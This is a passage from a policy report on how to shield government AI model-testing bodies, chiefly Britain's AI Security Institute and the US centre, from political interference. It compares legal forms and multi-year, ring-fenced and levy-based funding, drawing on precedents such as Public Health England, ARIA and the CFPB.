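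The informal reporting to a White House office that ABC News described in November is in some ways worse than an open transfer. To move the centre formally, the administration would have to issue orders, transfer money and probably notify the appropriations committees, and Congress would know whom to question. Under the informal arrangement, Raman remains the acting director while White House officials can give instructions. If somebody holds back a report, Congress may struggle to find out who did it. Presidents often claim that advice from close aides is privileged, so a test result could also become harder to obtain once an aide has included it in advice to the president.

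### Influence and freedom

People who favour bringing testers closer to political leaders can cite the US centre, which was far from them in 2026. That year the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the centre played only a marginal part in these decisions. It appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but its results seem to have had little effect on an argument among cabinet members, presidential aides and business leaders. Transformer considers AISI more influential, partly because of Leung's work for the prime minister and AISI's partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. Leaders who see test results regularly may also be more willing to pay for them.

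ABC News reported that critics of the White House arrangement worry that political staff could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A president or prime minister has more reason than a standards agency to care how a finding affects an investment, a trade negotiation or an election. Staff who see those leaders often will learn which results are unwelcome.

Both arguments have some merit, but the events of 2026 do not show that distance alone protects candour. The administration stopped the US centre's publications in June, while the centre was still inside a respected standards agency and months before the reported plan to move its officials. AISI, by contrast, has continued to publish test results since it moved to the prime minister's office. In November it wrote Burnham a letter (AI Security Institute, 2026), which Number 10 released the next day.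 The British evidence covers only a few months under one prime minister, who may have had no strong reason to suppress anything. Still, it suggests that a testing body's location matters less than whether anyone above it can stop a report.

A law could also give testers access to leaders without letting those leaders manage them. It could entitle the director to brief the president or prime minister at any time while leaving hiring, test methods and publication to the testing body. The House committee's bill provides a direct line to the National Security Council but does not reserve those decisions for the testing body.

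### Hosting by contract

A government can also hire an outside organisation to act as host. The United States has done this since the Second World War through federally funded research and development centres. A university, company or non-profit runs the laboratory and employs its staff, while a federal agency sponsors it and supplies most of its money. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for NASA, and MITRE, a non-profit, runs a cybersecurity centre for NIST.

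The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory on this model. The laboratory's staff would study how to evaluate models, test them for security risks and advise on export controls. Because they would not be federal employees, the laboratory could hire faster and pay more than NIST. The federation expects that the chance to publish would attract researchers who would not join the civil service. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares a larger version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million.

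The US centre would still be needed alongside the laboratory. Federal rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to judge a contract laboratory's work, and the proposal gives that job to the centre. The department would have to show that no existing laboratory could meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days, and choose an organisation to run the new one. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

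A contract changes who controls the testers, but the government keeps a good deal of power. The contractor normally chooses the laboratory's director, sometimes with the sponsor's approval. The sponsor sets the goals and approves the projects, and the contract determines who must clear a publication. The proposal cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should find out and let its scientists decide how. It also reports that the Department of Energy increased its oversight after concerns about how it managed its laboratories, and that people then complained of micromanagement.

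A contract also does not guarantee money. Sponsoring agreements can last up to five years and are renewable, so one could outlast a president, but the money usually still depends on annual appropriations. In February 2024 JPL laid off about 530 people, roughly 8% of its workforce, because NASA expected a deep cut to its Mars Sample Return mission and Congress had not yet settled that year's budget. A testing laboratory that lost 8% of its staff that quickly might lose all its expertise in a field such as biological weapons.

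Several possible sponsors can help more than a long agreement. JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, often on secret defence questions. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused new members DARPA had chosen, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's contract end, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons became its sponsor. An AI laboratory that could take work from Commerce, Energy and the intelligence agencies could likewise turn to the others if one of them objected to its findings.

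*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will make it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral experts, so private auditors should do more of the testing under federal oversight. A clearinghouse would accredit these auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers could no longer choose their own. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

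With many auditors, no government could stop all the testing by dismissing one director or cutting one laboratory's budget. But officials could put pressure on the clearinghouse, which would decide who was fit to audit and who got the work. It would also need a head, a budget and perhaps a host of its own. Auditors that depended on it for accreditation might avoid findings that annoyed the government. Developers could also refuse to opt in. Most private auditors would lack the secret knowledge needed for some tests of biological weapon and cyberattack risks, so the government would still need its own testers for those.

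## Arm's-length forms in British government

In Britain, a testing body can gain some distance from ministers without leaving the public sector. The government recognises three kinds of arm's-length body: executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies (NDPBs) and non-ministerial departments. Ministers fund and answer for these bodies but do not direct them day to day. The Cabinet Office counted 304 of them in *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024), with more than £220 billion of public money between them. AISI is not included because it is a unit inside a department.

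| Form | Does it need an Act? | Who employs the staff | Who answers to Parliament | How it can close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department | No | The department, as civil servants | A minister | The minister decides |
| Executive agency | No | The department, as civil servants | A minister, and the chief executive for money and operations | The minister decides, with approval from Treasury and Cabinet Office ministers |
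| NDPB | Usually, though some are companies | The body itself, as public servants | A minister, although the body runs itself | By Act if an Act created it, unless that Act lets ministers dissolve it |
| Non-ministerial department | Often, though a prime minister can create one | The department itself, as civil servants | Usually a minister from another department | By Act if an Act created it |

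AISI's position is the weakest of these. It closely fits the "offices and taskforces" category in the Cabinet Office's official guide, *Classification Of Public Bodies*. Ministers set up these bodies at their discretion, the department's accounts don't show their spending separately, and they usually last less than three years. AISI reached three years in November 2026.

An executive agency, such as the Met Office, is legally part of its department but has its own chief executive and accounts. The Cabinet Office's *Executive Agencies* requires each agency to agree a framework document with its department, setting out who decides what, and to have a corporate plan covering at least the next three years. The chief executive may approach the minister directly and normally gives evidence when a parliamentary committee asks about the agency's work. A minister who decides to close an agency announces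 this to Parliament in a written statement, and MPs do not vote on the decision.

A non-departmental public body (NDPB) is a separate legal person, so it can sign its own contracts with developers. Ministers normally appoint its chair and other non-executive board members, and they set its budget. Most NDPBs with large continuing duties are based on an Act of Parliament, partly because the Treasury expects Parliament to legislate for significant new services. A few are companies, which ministers can create without an Act. AWE, the company that builds Britain's nuclear warheads, became an NDPB in 2021.

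Non-ministerial departments, such as the Competition and Markets Authority, are not headed by a minister, and Parliament usually votes their money separately. The UK Statistics Authority has this form and reports directly to Parliament, which might appeal to people who want AI testers to do the same. But the Treasury advises that this form is "rarely the right solution", because Parliament dislikes losing a minister it can hold to account and because the form suits fairly large organisations.

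### The three tests

A department that wants a new arm's-length body must persuade ministers in both the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies* permits one only "as a last resort", and only if its work meets at least one of three tests.

One test for arm's-length status is whether the function is technical and needs outside expertise. AI testing easily meets it, since most people who can break a frontier model's safeguards work in industry or at universities. But AISI has already hired many such people as civil servants, so its need for experts does not show that it has to leave its department.

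Another test is whether the public must see the work done "with absolute political impartiality". This applies less clearly to AI testing. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is not a party-political question, but the choice of which dangers to test for is partly political, as the argument over bias in 2025 showed. Impartiality matters most when a government has a stake in the result, for example because it wants the developer to invest in the country.

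The remaining test, which covers functions that must be performed "independently of ministers to establish facts and/or figures with integrity", fits AISI best. Its test results are facts that ministers may dislike, much as they may dislike a gloomy forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. But AISI also advises departments on their defences and briefs security agencies, and Treasury rules bar arm's-length bodies from taking over functions that properly belong to a department. If AISI left its department, some of this advisory work might have to remain there.

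To win approval, the department must meet a test and also explain why it could not do the work itself. The Treasury has a good counterargument to that explanation. Its advice is that "independence is achieved by specifying how the ALB is to operate", whatever its legal form. A minister could use that reasoning to keep AISI in place and promise it freedom to publish, but the next minister could withdraw the promise.

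Existing bodies must also show periodically that they still meet one of the tests. The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) criticises the tests, unchanged since 2010, as too narrow for a modern state. The Institute considers the "last resort" rule distracting at best, and says it has undermined morale in public bodies and contributed to the abolition of useful ones.

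### Public Health England, NHS England and ARIA

Public Health England shows how little agency status protects a body that has fallen out of favour. It was an executive agency of the health department, and under its framework agreement it was free to speak and publish on the scientific evidence. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that he would replace it. Many staff had already learned of the plan from a newspaper.

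Hancock did not need an Act because PHE mostly carried out duties that the law gave to him, which he could reassign. A new agency took over infectious diseases, and the health department took back much of the work on problems such as smoking and obesity. PHE stopped operating in the autumn of 2021. The government had reasons to want a single body for pandemics, but the Institute for Government concluded that prejudice against "quangos", a dismissive name for public bodies, had influenced the closure. A minister who disliked AISI's findings could do something similar, breaking up the testing team while truthfully saying that the testing would continue.

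NHS England had much stronger legal protection. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 created it as an NDPB to run the health service in England, and ministers wanted to keep politicians out of daily decisions. In March 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that he would abolish it to bring the service back under "democratic control".

The government expected abolishing NHS England to take about two years, largely because Parliament would have to change the law, but it started before a new Act was in place. A chief executive took over within weeks to manage the transition, and ministers said they would cut the combined staff of NHS England and the health department by about half. The 2012 Act still had some value, because ministers had to tell Parliament who would take over each legal duty. But the Act could not keep people in jobs that were about to disappear, and AISI's engineers would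 probably leave even sooner in the same position.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has a more unusual safeguard. Its founding Act of 2022 lets ministers dissolve it by regulations, but only after ten years. Until February 2032, closing ARIA would require a new Act. The delay was meant to give ambitious research time to produce results before a minister could end it. By contrast, the American bills for the US centre would protect it for a few years and then expire.

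The ten-year clause does not protect ARIA's budget, which ministers still set, or keep ARIA at a distance from industry. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, complained in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to keep the post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government had assessed it. A testing body with ARIA's legal protection would need stricter rules on outside jobs and should probably not copy ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law.

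A body created by an Act can still have almost no security. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, proposed by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, would create an AI Authority but let the secretary of state change its functions or dissolve it by regulations. The secretary of state would first have to consult, but could choose whom to ask.

### The argument over AISI

Ministers themselves once planned to move AISI to arm's length. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a forthcoming bill would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. He repeated the plan to MPs a month later (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*).

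The commitment then faded. In March 2025, when an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute, junior minister Feryal Clark still promised legislation on the most powerful models. In July another MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not mention legislation. She argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use".

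Calls for a law continued in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), where an MP asked for a "strengthened statutory remit" for AISI and regretted that the government would not introduce an AI bill that session. The Tony Blair Institute also favoured an independent AISI, but as a technical body with no regulatory powers.

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, argued for protecting AISI from politics in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He warned that if a British government in three years' time shared the US president's view of AI governance, ministers "could decide overnight to repurpose [AISI] or even shut it down". He had proposed a bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test models before and after release and advise both the government and Parliament. The bill was unsuccessful in the random ballot that gives peers time for their own proposals.

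Tarassenko also wanted ministers to be able to regulate quickly on AISI's advice, if necessary by using regulations to amend Acts of Parliament. That would give the institute's findings more weight, but it would also give companies and ministers more reason to pressure the people who wrote them.

Other peers were wary of new rules. Lord Young of Acton argued that Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Mythos showed that companies already have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Lord Harper praised AISI but opposed a single AI regulator. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, said that ministers were proud of the institute and would give it the funding it needed through the spending review. In her main reply, she did not take up the proposal for a statutory body. When a peer asked later that month for a power to delay dangerous launches, she again pointed to existing regulators,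 according to Westminster Brief.

This answer does not address Tarassenko's main question, which was how to stop a future government from closing the testers. Regulating AI at the point of use would not prevent that. The answer is otherwise reasonable, since a medicines regulator may well understand the risks of AI in medicine better than a central AI regulator would.

The Guardian reported that plans for a safety law had lapsed by September 2026. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Narayan said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, but a technology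 lawyer told the website Tech Policy Press that this was an overstatement. On 1 December Khan (2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*) reported that Burnham had set out four principles for AI, including independent verification, but had not committed to a new law.

Lack of parliamentary time may explain part of this reluctance. The Cabinet Office warns departments that they usually bid for about twice as many bills as a session can hold. This shortage makes it hard to put AISI into law, but it would help AISI afterwards, because a government that wanted to abolish it would have to use a slot that could go to another bill.

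### What AISI could lose

The most serious drawback of distancing AISI from ministers may be slower access to secret intelligence. AISI shares findings with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its staff can work with officials there as fellow civil servants. An NDPB would need formal agreements on who could see what. AWE's work on warheads shows that an NDPB can handle extremely sensitive secrets, but AWE serves one department on a programme that ministers control closely. Intelligence officers might be more cautious with a body whose purpose included telling the public things that ministers would rather keep quiet.

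Ministers might also hear about dangerous results later than they do now. AISI's leaders currently work in the same office as the prime minister's advisers. An independent board might want to check a finding before sending it on, which would usually be sensible but could delay the warning by days when a company is about to release a model. An Act could require the director to warn ministers of urgent dangers immediately, without giving ministers a say over the final report.

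Responsibility would become less clear too. At present, a minister has to explain to MPs why AISI missed a serious danger. If AISI were independent, the minister could blame the board, and the board could blame the budget the minister had set. Starmer's case against NHS England rested largely on this kind of problem. The problem is less worrying for a body that only reports facts than for one that runs hospitals, but Parliament would still need to know who had decided not to test a particular model.

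The move would also take up time. Staff would need new contracts and perhaps new pensions, ministers would have to appoint a board, and the new body would face its first official review within about two years. Under the approval guidance, new arm's-length bodies are expected to be more than 60 miles from central London unless they win an exemption. Without one, the body could not be in London, where AISI now works, or in Oxford or Cambridge, and some of AISI's specialists would surely refuse to relocate.

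Making AISI an executive agency would avoid some of this disruption. Its staff would remain civil servants and could keep their links with the security agencies. The institute would have its own accounts, so MPs could see a budget cut, and its framework document could state its right to publish. Ministers could still close it, as they closed PHE, but they could make the change now without waiting for a bill and ask Parliament for stronger protection later.

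## Multi-year and ring-fenced budgets

None of these legal forms guarantees a testing body its funding. The damage from a poor budget year depends partly on how long the body may keep its money and whether its host may spend it on something else.

### How long American money lasts

US agencies usually have a deadline to "obligate" the money Congress appropriates, which means committing it legally, for example by signing a contract. Unless the law sets a different date, the deadline is 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. After the deadline, the agency has five more years to pay the resulting bills.

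The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), a spending bill for the Commerce Department and several other agencies, sets different deadlines for different programmes. The first three examples below come from that bill.

| Type of money | Deadline for committing it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-year | End of the fiscal year | $288.5 million for the Census Bureau's current surveys |
| Two-year | End of the following fiscal year | $46 million for the agency that manages federal radio spectrum |
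| No-year | None | $1 billion for NIST's research |
| Advance | Set by law, but Congress votes the money at least a year early | Medical care for veterans |

One-year money suits a testing body badly. If security clearances delay ten new hires until October, the body loses the money it set aside for their salaries, so its managers have a reason to spend it on something less useful in September. No-year money, which doesn't expire, lets them wait. With an advance appropriation, the body knows its budget before the year begins and can keep working if Congress misses its deadline.

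Congress can still cancel any of this money by passing another law. From the 1970s it funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supports local radio and television stations, two years ahead, largely to protect broadcasters from political pressure. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress cancelled the $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. The corporation announced within weeks that it would close, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it. Because of the advance funding, opponents had to pass a law to stop the money instead of declining to renew it, but they had enough votes to do so.

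### AISI's settlement

Britain's multi-year budgets come from spending reviews. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and their capital budgets until 2029–30. The British government counts most research and development as capital spending, so AISI, which DSIT funded from its research budget, got the longer budget period.

In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". This cuts the budget by about 9% in 2026–27 and then freezes it. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. AISI's costs may well rise faster than that, since it competes for staff with some of the world's richest companies.

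The settlement is also less firm than its annual figures suggest. DSIT called the figures "a guide" and reserved the right to move money between years, or away from work that was not producing the expected results. AISI's money was only about 0.4% of the £15.2 billion of capital that DSIT asked Parliament to approve for 2026–27.

Departments normally return unspent money to the Treasury at the end of the year. With Treasury approval, they can carry some of it forward through Budget Exchange. A memorandum published by the UK Parliament shows the science department moving £180 million for EU programmes into later years this way. AISI could therefore keep unspent money, but only if its department asked and the Treasury agreed.

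A new spending review can also reopen the later years of an earlier one. In 2024 the government said it would hold a review every two years, so the next would be due in 2027, well before AISI's settlement ends.

Even so, a budget settlement offers much more protection than an announcement. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its Conservative predecessor had promised them without setting aside the money. Labour revived the supercomputer a year later. Researchers could wait for a machine, but a testing body that went a year without its budget would probably lose its staff.

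AISI's settlement appears to have survived the move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation does not mention AISI's budget, but money normally follows a function to its new department. For example, Beyond the Vote (2026) records that £580 million was transferred when the Cabinet Office took over a security fund from the Foreign Office. Ministers also treated at least part of DSIT's settlement as still in force. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that a minister confirmed the £9.22 billion budget of UKRI, the main public research funder. In November, ABC News put AISI's budget at about eight times the US centre's, which also implies close to £60 million a year.

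The move may even have helped. Three months later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an "additional" £120 million for AISI. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, included the money in the October Budget. If ministers spread it evenly over the last three years of the settlement, AISI would have £100 million a year. They could also reverse the increase at the next review.

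### What a ring-fence stops

A ring-fence reserves money for a named body or purpose. H.R. 8845 contains a strict one. The bill sets aside $274.6 million of NIST's $1 billion in research funding for local projects that members of Congress have chosen, and this money "may not be transferred for any other purpose". NIST's director would not be allowed to use any of it to test AI models.

A ring-fence would protect a testing body from its host, but not from whoever sets the next budget. In 2010 the British government ring-fenced £4.6 billion a year for science until 2015. Ministers could not spend the money on other things, but the amount did not rise with inflation. The government also cut capital spending on science, which was outside the ring-fence, by roughly 40%.

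Ring-fencing also has a drawback. If a dangerous model appears mid-year and the testers need more computing power, their host may have less spare money to give them because it has ring-fenced funds for other programmes. A testing body should therefore seek a guaranteed minimum that its host can add to, rather than a fixed amount.

### The US centre's money

The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for the US centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. This wording set a maximum for the centre but no minimum, so NIST could have given it $1 million and still followed the instruction.

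Even a minimum in such a statement would not have legally bound NIST, because the statement explains the law but is not part of it. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), after the Indian Health Service ended a programme for disabled children that it had paid for out of a lump sum. The Court held unanimously that judges could not review how an agency divides a lump sum, even if Congress had expected it to continue a particular programme. Agencies usually follow the committees' instructions anyway, because they will need money from the same committees next year.

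How long the centre's money lasts is less of a problem. Its $10 million came from NIST's research account, which holds no-year money, so NIST does not automatically lose the funds if hiring is delayed. But NIST's managers can use any unspent balance for other research.

Congress is considering larger sums. The House Science Committee's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Obernolte's broader draft includes $100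 million a year from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* notes that the president's science adviser told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources.

These are only authorizations, so the appropriations committees could ignore them. H.R. 8845, one of their bills for 2027, leaves $725 million for NIST research after the local projects, but its section on NIST does not name the centre or reserve any money for it. Committees often put the amounts for small programmes in the reports that accompany their bills, as they did for the centre in 2026, but NIST's lawyers could treat those amounts as advice.

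The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The opening pages of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* support NIST's research on AI, along with quantum computing, weather and other fields. The two chambers still had to agree on a final law, so the centre entered the new year without knowing its budget.

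### A worked example

Suppose a testing centre receives $20 million a year. It budgets $12 million for 48 testers, who each cost $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, and $8 million for computing power, laboratory work and security. Hiring takes longer than expected in the first year, so the centre ends the year with all 48 testers in place but $4 million unspent. Its grant then falls to $10 million.

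The centre could try to save jobs by spending almost the whole grant on salaries, but its testers would then have little computing power. We assume instead that it keeps spending 60% of its money on salaries.

| Type of funding | Money in year two | Testers in year two | Testers in year three if the cut continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year | $10 million | 24 | 24 |
| No-year, with a $4 million reserve | $14 million | 33 | 24 |
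| Five-year settlement that the government honours | $20 million | 48 | 48 |

With one-year money, the centre loses its $4 million surplus at the end of year one and half its testers soon afterwards. With no-year money, it keeps the surplus and can afford 33 testers in year two. If Congress restores the grant in year three, the centre has to replace 15 people instead of 24. If the cut continues, the surplus has only delayed the other nine losses by a year.

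To keep all 48 testers through year two, the centre would need a reserve of $10 million, half its annual grant. That much unspent money would be hard to defend. Members of Congress regularly cancel unspent balances to pay for other things, and a critic could reasonably ask why the centre needed another $20 million when it still had $10 million unspent.

The five-year settlement protects everyone only if the government keeps to it. If ministers reopen it in year two, the centre is no better off than with a one-year budget, and perhaps worse off if it has signed long contracts for computing power.

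In the United States, a late budget can make a cut much deeper than it looks. Suppose Congress funds the centre at the old rate for the first four months of year two, then sets the full year's grant at $10 million. A centre with no reserve that kept all its staff would already have spent about $6.7 million, leaving $3.3 million for the last eight months, enough for only 12 testers. A cautious director would avoid this by freezing hiring and delaying contracts as soon as a cut seemed possible, so the threat of a cut would reduce testing even if Congress never passed one.

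These figures are also somewhat optimistic because they leave out redundancy payments and assume the centre chooses who leaves. In practice, the best testers would probably leave first.

### Withholding money that Congress has voted

A president who cannot persuade Congress to cut a testing body's budget may still be able to stop it from spending the money. The simplest way is through apportionment, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, divides each appropriation into portions, usually by quarter or project. An agency breaks the law if it spends more than OMB has released. The procedure is supposed to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends, but OMB can also attach conditions. In July 2025 a footnote in an apportionment stopped the National Institutes of Health from issuing new research grants. OMB reversed the decision that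 evening, after news of it had spread.

OMB has had to publish its apportionments since 2022, which makes such footnotes easier to find. In March 2025 the Trump administration took down the website that listed them, arguing that it revealed confidential decisions. Courts ordered OMB to restore the site, and OMB did so that August.

The main limit on withholding is the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars. The Act lets a president delay spending within the fiscal year, called a deferral, to prepare for contingencies or to save money through efficiency, but not because he dislikes the programme. He may also ask Congress to cancel the money permanently, called a rescission, and withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, he must release the money.

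A president can get around this rule by making the request late in the fiscal year. On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, most of which would expire on 30 September. The money would expire before the 45 days ended, so Congress could stop the cancellation only by acting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, considers such late requests illegal. On 26 September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued, and the money expired four days later.

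No-year money would defeat this tactic, since the president would have to release it after 45 days if Congress did nothing. This is perhaps the best reason for a testing body to want it. But no-year money also has no spending deadline, so an official who wants to hold up spending can announce a review and let it drag on.

Courts can order withheld payments to resume, but often too late. In October 2025 the administration stopped paying its share of a new rail tunnel under the Hudson River, saying it was reviewing the project's contracts. Construction stopped in February 2026, putting about 1,000 people out of work. After a federal judge ordered the payments to resume, the builders could recall their crews, but a testing body in the same position could not count on getting its specialists back.

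New York and New Jersey brought that case, but a testing body might have no equally powerful ally to sue for it. In the foreign aid case, the Supreme Court indicated that the 1974 Act probably bars private groups from suing to enforce appropriations as the aid groups had tried to do. The Act does let the head of GAO sue. GAO found several illegal withholdings in 2025, including money for health research and for Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, but its head, Gene Dodaro, did not sue over them. His 15-year term ended that December, and the president nominates the successor.

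The US centre is currently too weakly protected for most of these rules to matter. If the White House wanted to cut the centre's funding, NIST could spend its $10 million on other AI research without withholding any money that Congress had voted. Congress could prevent this by requiring NIST, in the spending law itself, to spend at least $20 million on the centre, and by stating there that the money never expires and cannot be transferred. Withholding it would then normally require a request to Congress or a lawful reason for delay. Congress would have to pass the clause again each year to provide new money.

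A similar clause would do less in Britain, where an Estimate caps what a department may spend but does not oblige ministers to spend it. A minister who gave AISI only half of its £60 million would usually break no law. To prevent that, Parliament would have to give AISI its own Estimate and pass an Act requiring ministers to fund it adequately.

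## Funding from fees, levies and central bank income

A testing body could avoid some of these problems if its funding did not depend on an annual vote. Several public bodies get their money from fees, a central bank's income or a levy, which is a compulsory charge on an industry set under law. Companies cannot opt out of a levy, unlike the fees in the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse proposal.

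With all of these arrangements, somebody still decides how much money the body gets, and somebody can cut it off.

| Body | Who sets the amount | Who collects it, and from whom | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Its director, up to a legal cap | The Federal Reserve, from its own income | The director, by not asking, or Congress, by changing the law |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Its own board | The authority, from financial firms | Parliament, by changing the law |
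| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress, every year | The commission, from nuclear licence holders | Congress, every year |
| Food and Drug Administration (drug reviews) | A formula that Congress renews every five years | The agency, from drug companies | Congress, by not renewing the law, not releasing the fees or cutting the public grant too far |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The board, with a regulator's approval | The board, mainly from listed companies | The regulator, by rejecting the budget, or Congress |

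### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to protect people who borrow money or use other financial services. To keep the Bureau out of yearly budget fights, Congress gave it a claim on the income of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each quarter the Bureau's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a yearly cap.

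According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), Congress set the Bureau's cap at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, which were $4.98 billion. The cap was $597.6 million in fiscal 2013 and then rose each year with an index of public employees' pay and benefits.

The money the Bureau receives from the Federal Reserve never expires. The founding law bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers and exempts the money from apportionment by the White House budget office. The Federal Reserve has no control over how the Bureau spends the money. Taxpayers still bear the cost in normal times, because the Federal Reserve would otherwise pass the money to the Treasury.

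This design blocked most of the usual ways to cut an agency's funding, but it depended on the director requesting the money. In early 2018 Mick Mulvaney, acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under President Trump, requested nothing for one quarter and spent the Bureau's reserves instead. Requests grew to $729 million in fiscal 2024.

Payday lenders challenged this funding design in court, arguing that the Constitution lets agencies spend only money that Congress has appropriated and that a permanent claim on Federal Reserve money evaded this rule. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision by seven votes to two in May 2024. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024) held that a law is a valid appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency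 may spend it. The Constitution does not require a vote every year, so Congress could fund a testing body in the same way.

Congress can also reduce the funding, as it did in July 2025. A large tax and spending law lowered the Bureau's share from 12% to 6.5%, which cut the cap for that year from $823 million to $446 million. The law passed through a special process for budget bills that requires only a simple majority, so 41 senators could not block it. Senate Republicans had first proposed 0%, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that this did not qualify for the process. A funding formula may therefore be easier to repeal than the rest of a body's founding law.

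### The dispute over "earnings"

In February 2025 Trump dismissed the Bureau's director and put Russell Vought, the head of the White House budget office, in temporary charge. The next day Vought requested $0 for the coming quarter, saying the Bureau's reserves were excessive. Those reserves fell from $350 million in April to $115 million at the end of September. In October Vought said in an interview that he was working to "close down the agency".

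As the reserves ran out, Vought needed another reason not to ask the Federal Reserve for money, and the Justice Department gave him one in November. Under the 2010 law, the Bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department's lawyers interpreted as profits. The Federal Reserve had no profits because it had raised interest rates in 2022 to fight inflation and had since paid out more in interest than it received. On this reading, it could not lawfully give the Bureau anything. Vought asked Congress for money instead, without knowing whether Congress would provide any.

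This argument had some basis in the statute's wording. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) points out that Congress could have given the Bureau an open-ended claim on the Federal Reserve, or let it charge the firms it regulates, as it did for other offices in the same law. Congress chose the word "earnings" instead, so the word presumably sets some limit.

Three federal judges have nonetheless rejected the Office of Legal Counsel's funding theory, including Amy Berman Jackson in Washington on 30 December 2025 and Edward Davila in California in March 2026. Davila found that the director has a duty to request the money the Bureau needs and no authority to calculate another agency's earnings (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). He also held that "earnings" here means revenue. Goodwin's *Court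 Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains that Congress normally writes "net earnings" when it means profits.

The Federal Reserve had never supported Vought's reading. Jerome Powell, then its chair, had told Congress that the Fed was "required to make those payments" even at a loss, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *District court refuses to modify preliminary injunction against CFPB* (2025). The third ruling came on 25 September 2026, in a case that 22 states and the District of Columbia brought in Oregon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought* records that Judge Ann Aiken defined the earnings as gross revenue, with no deduction for expenses.

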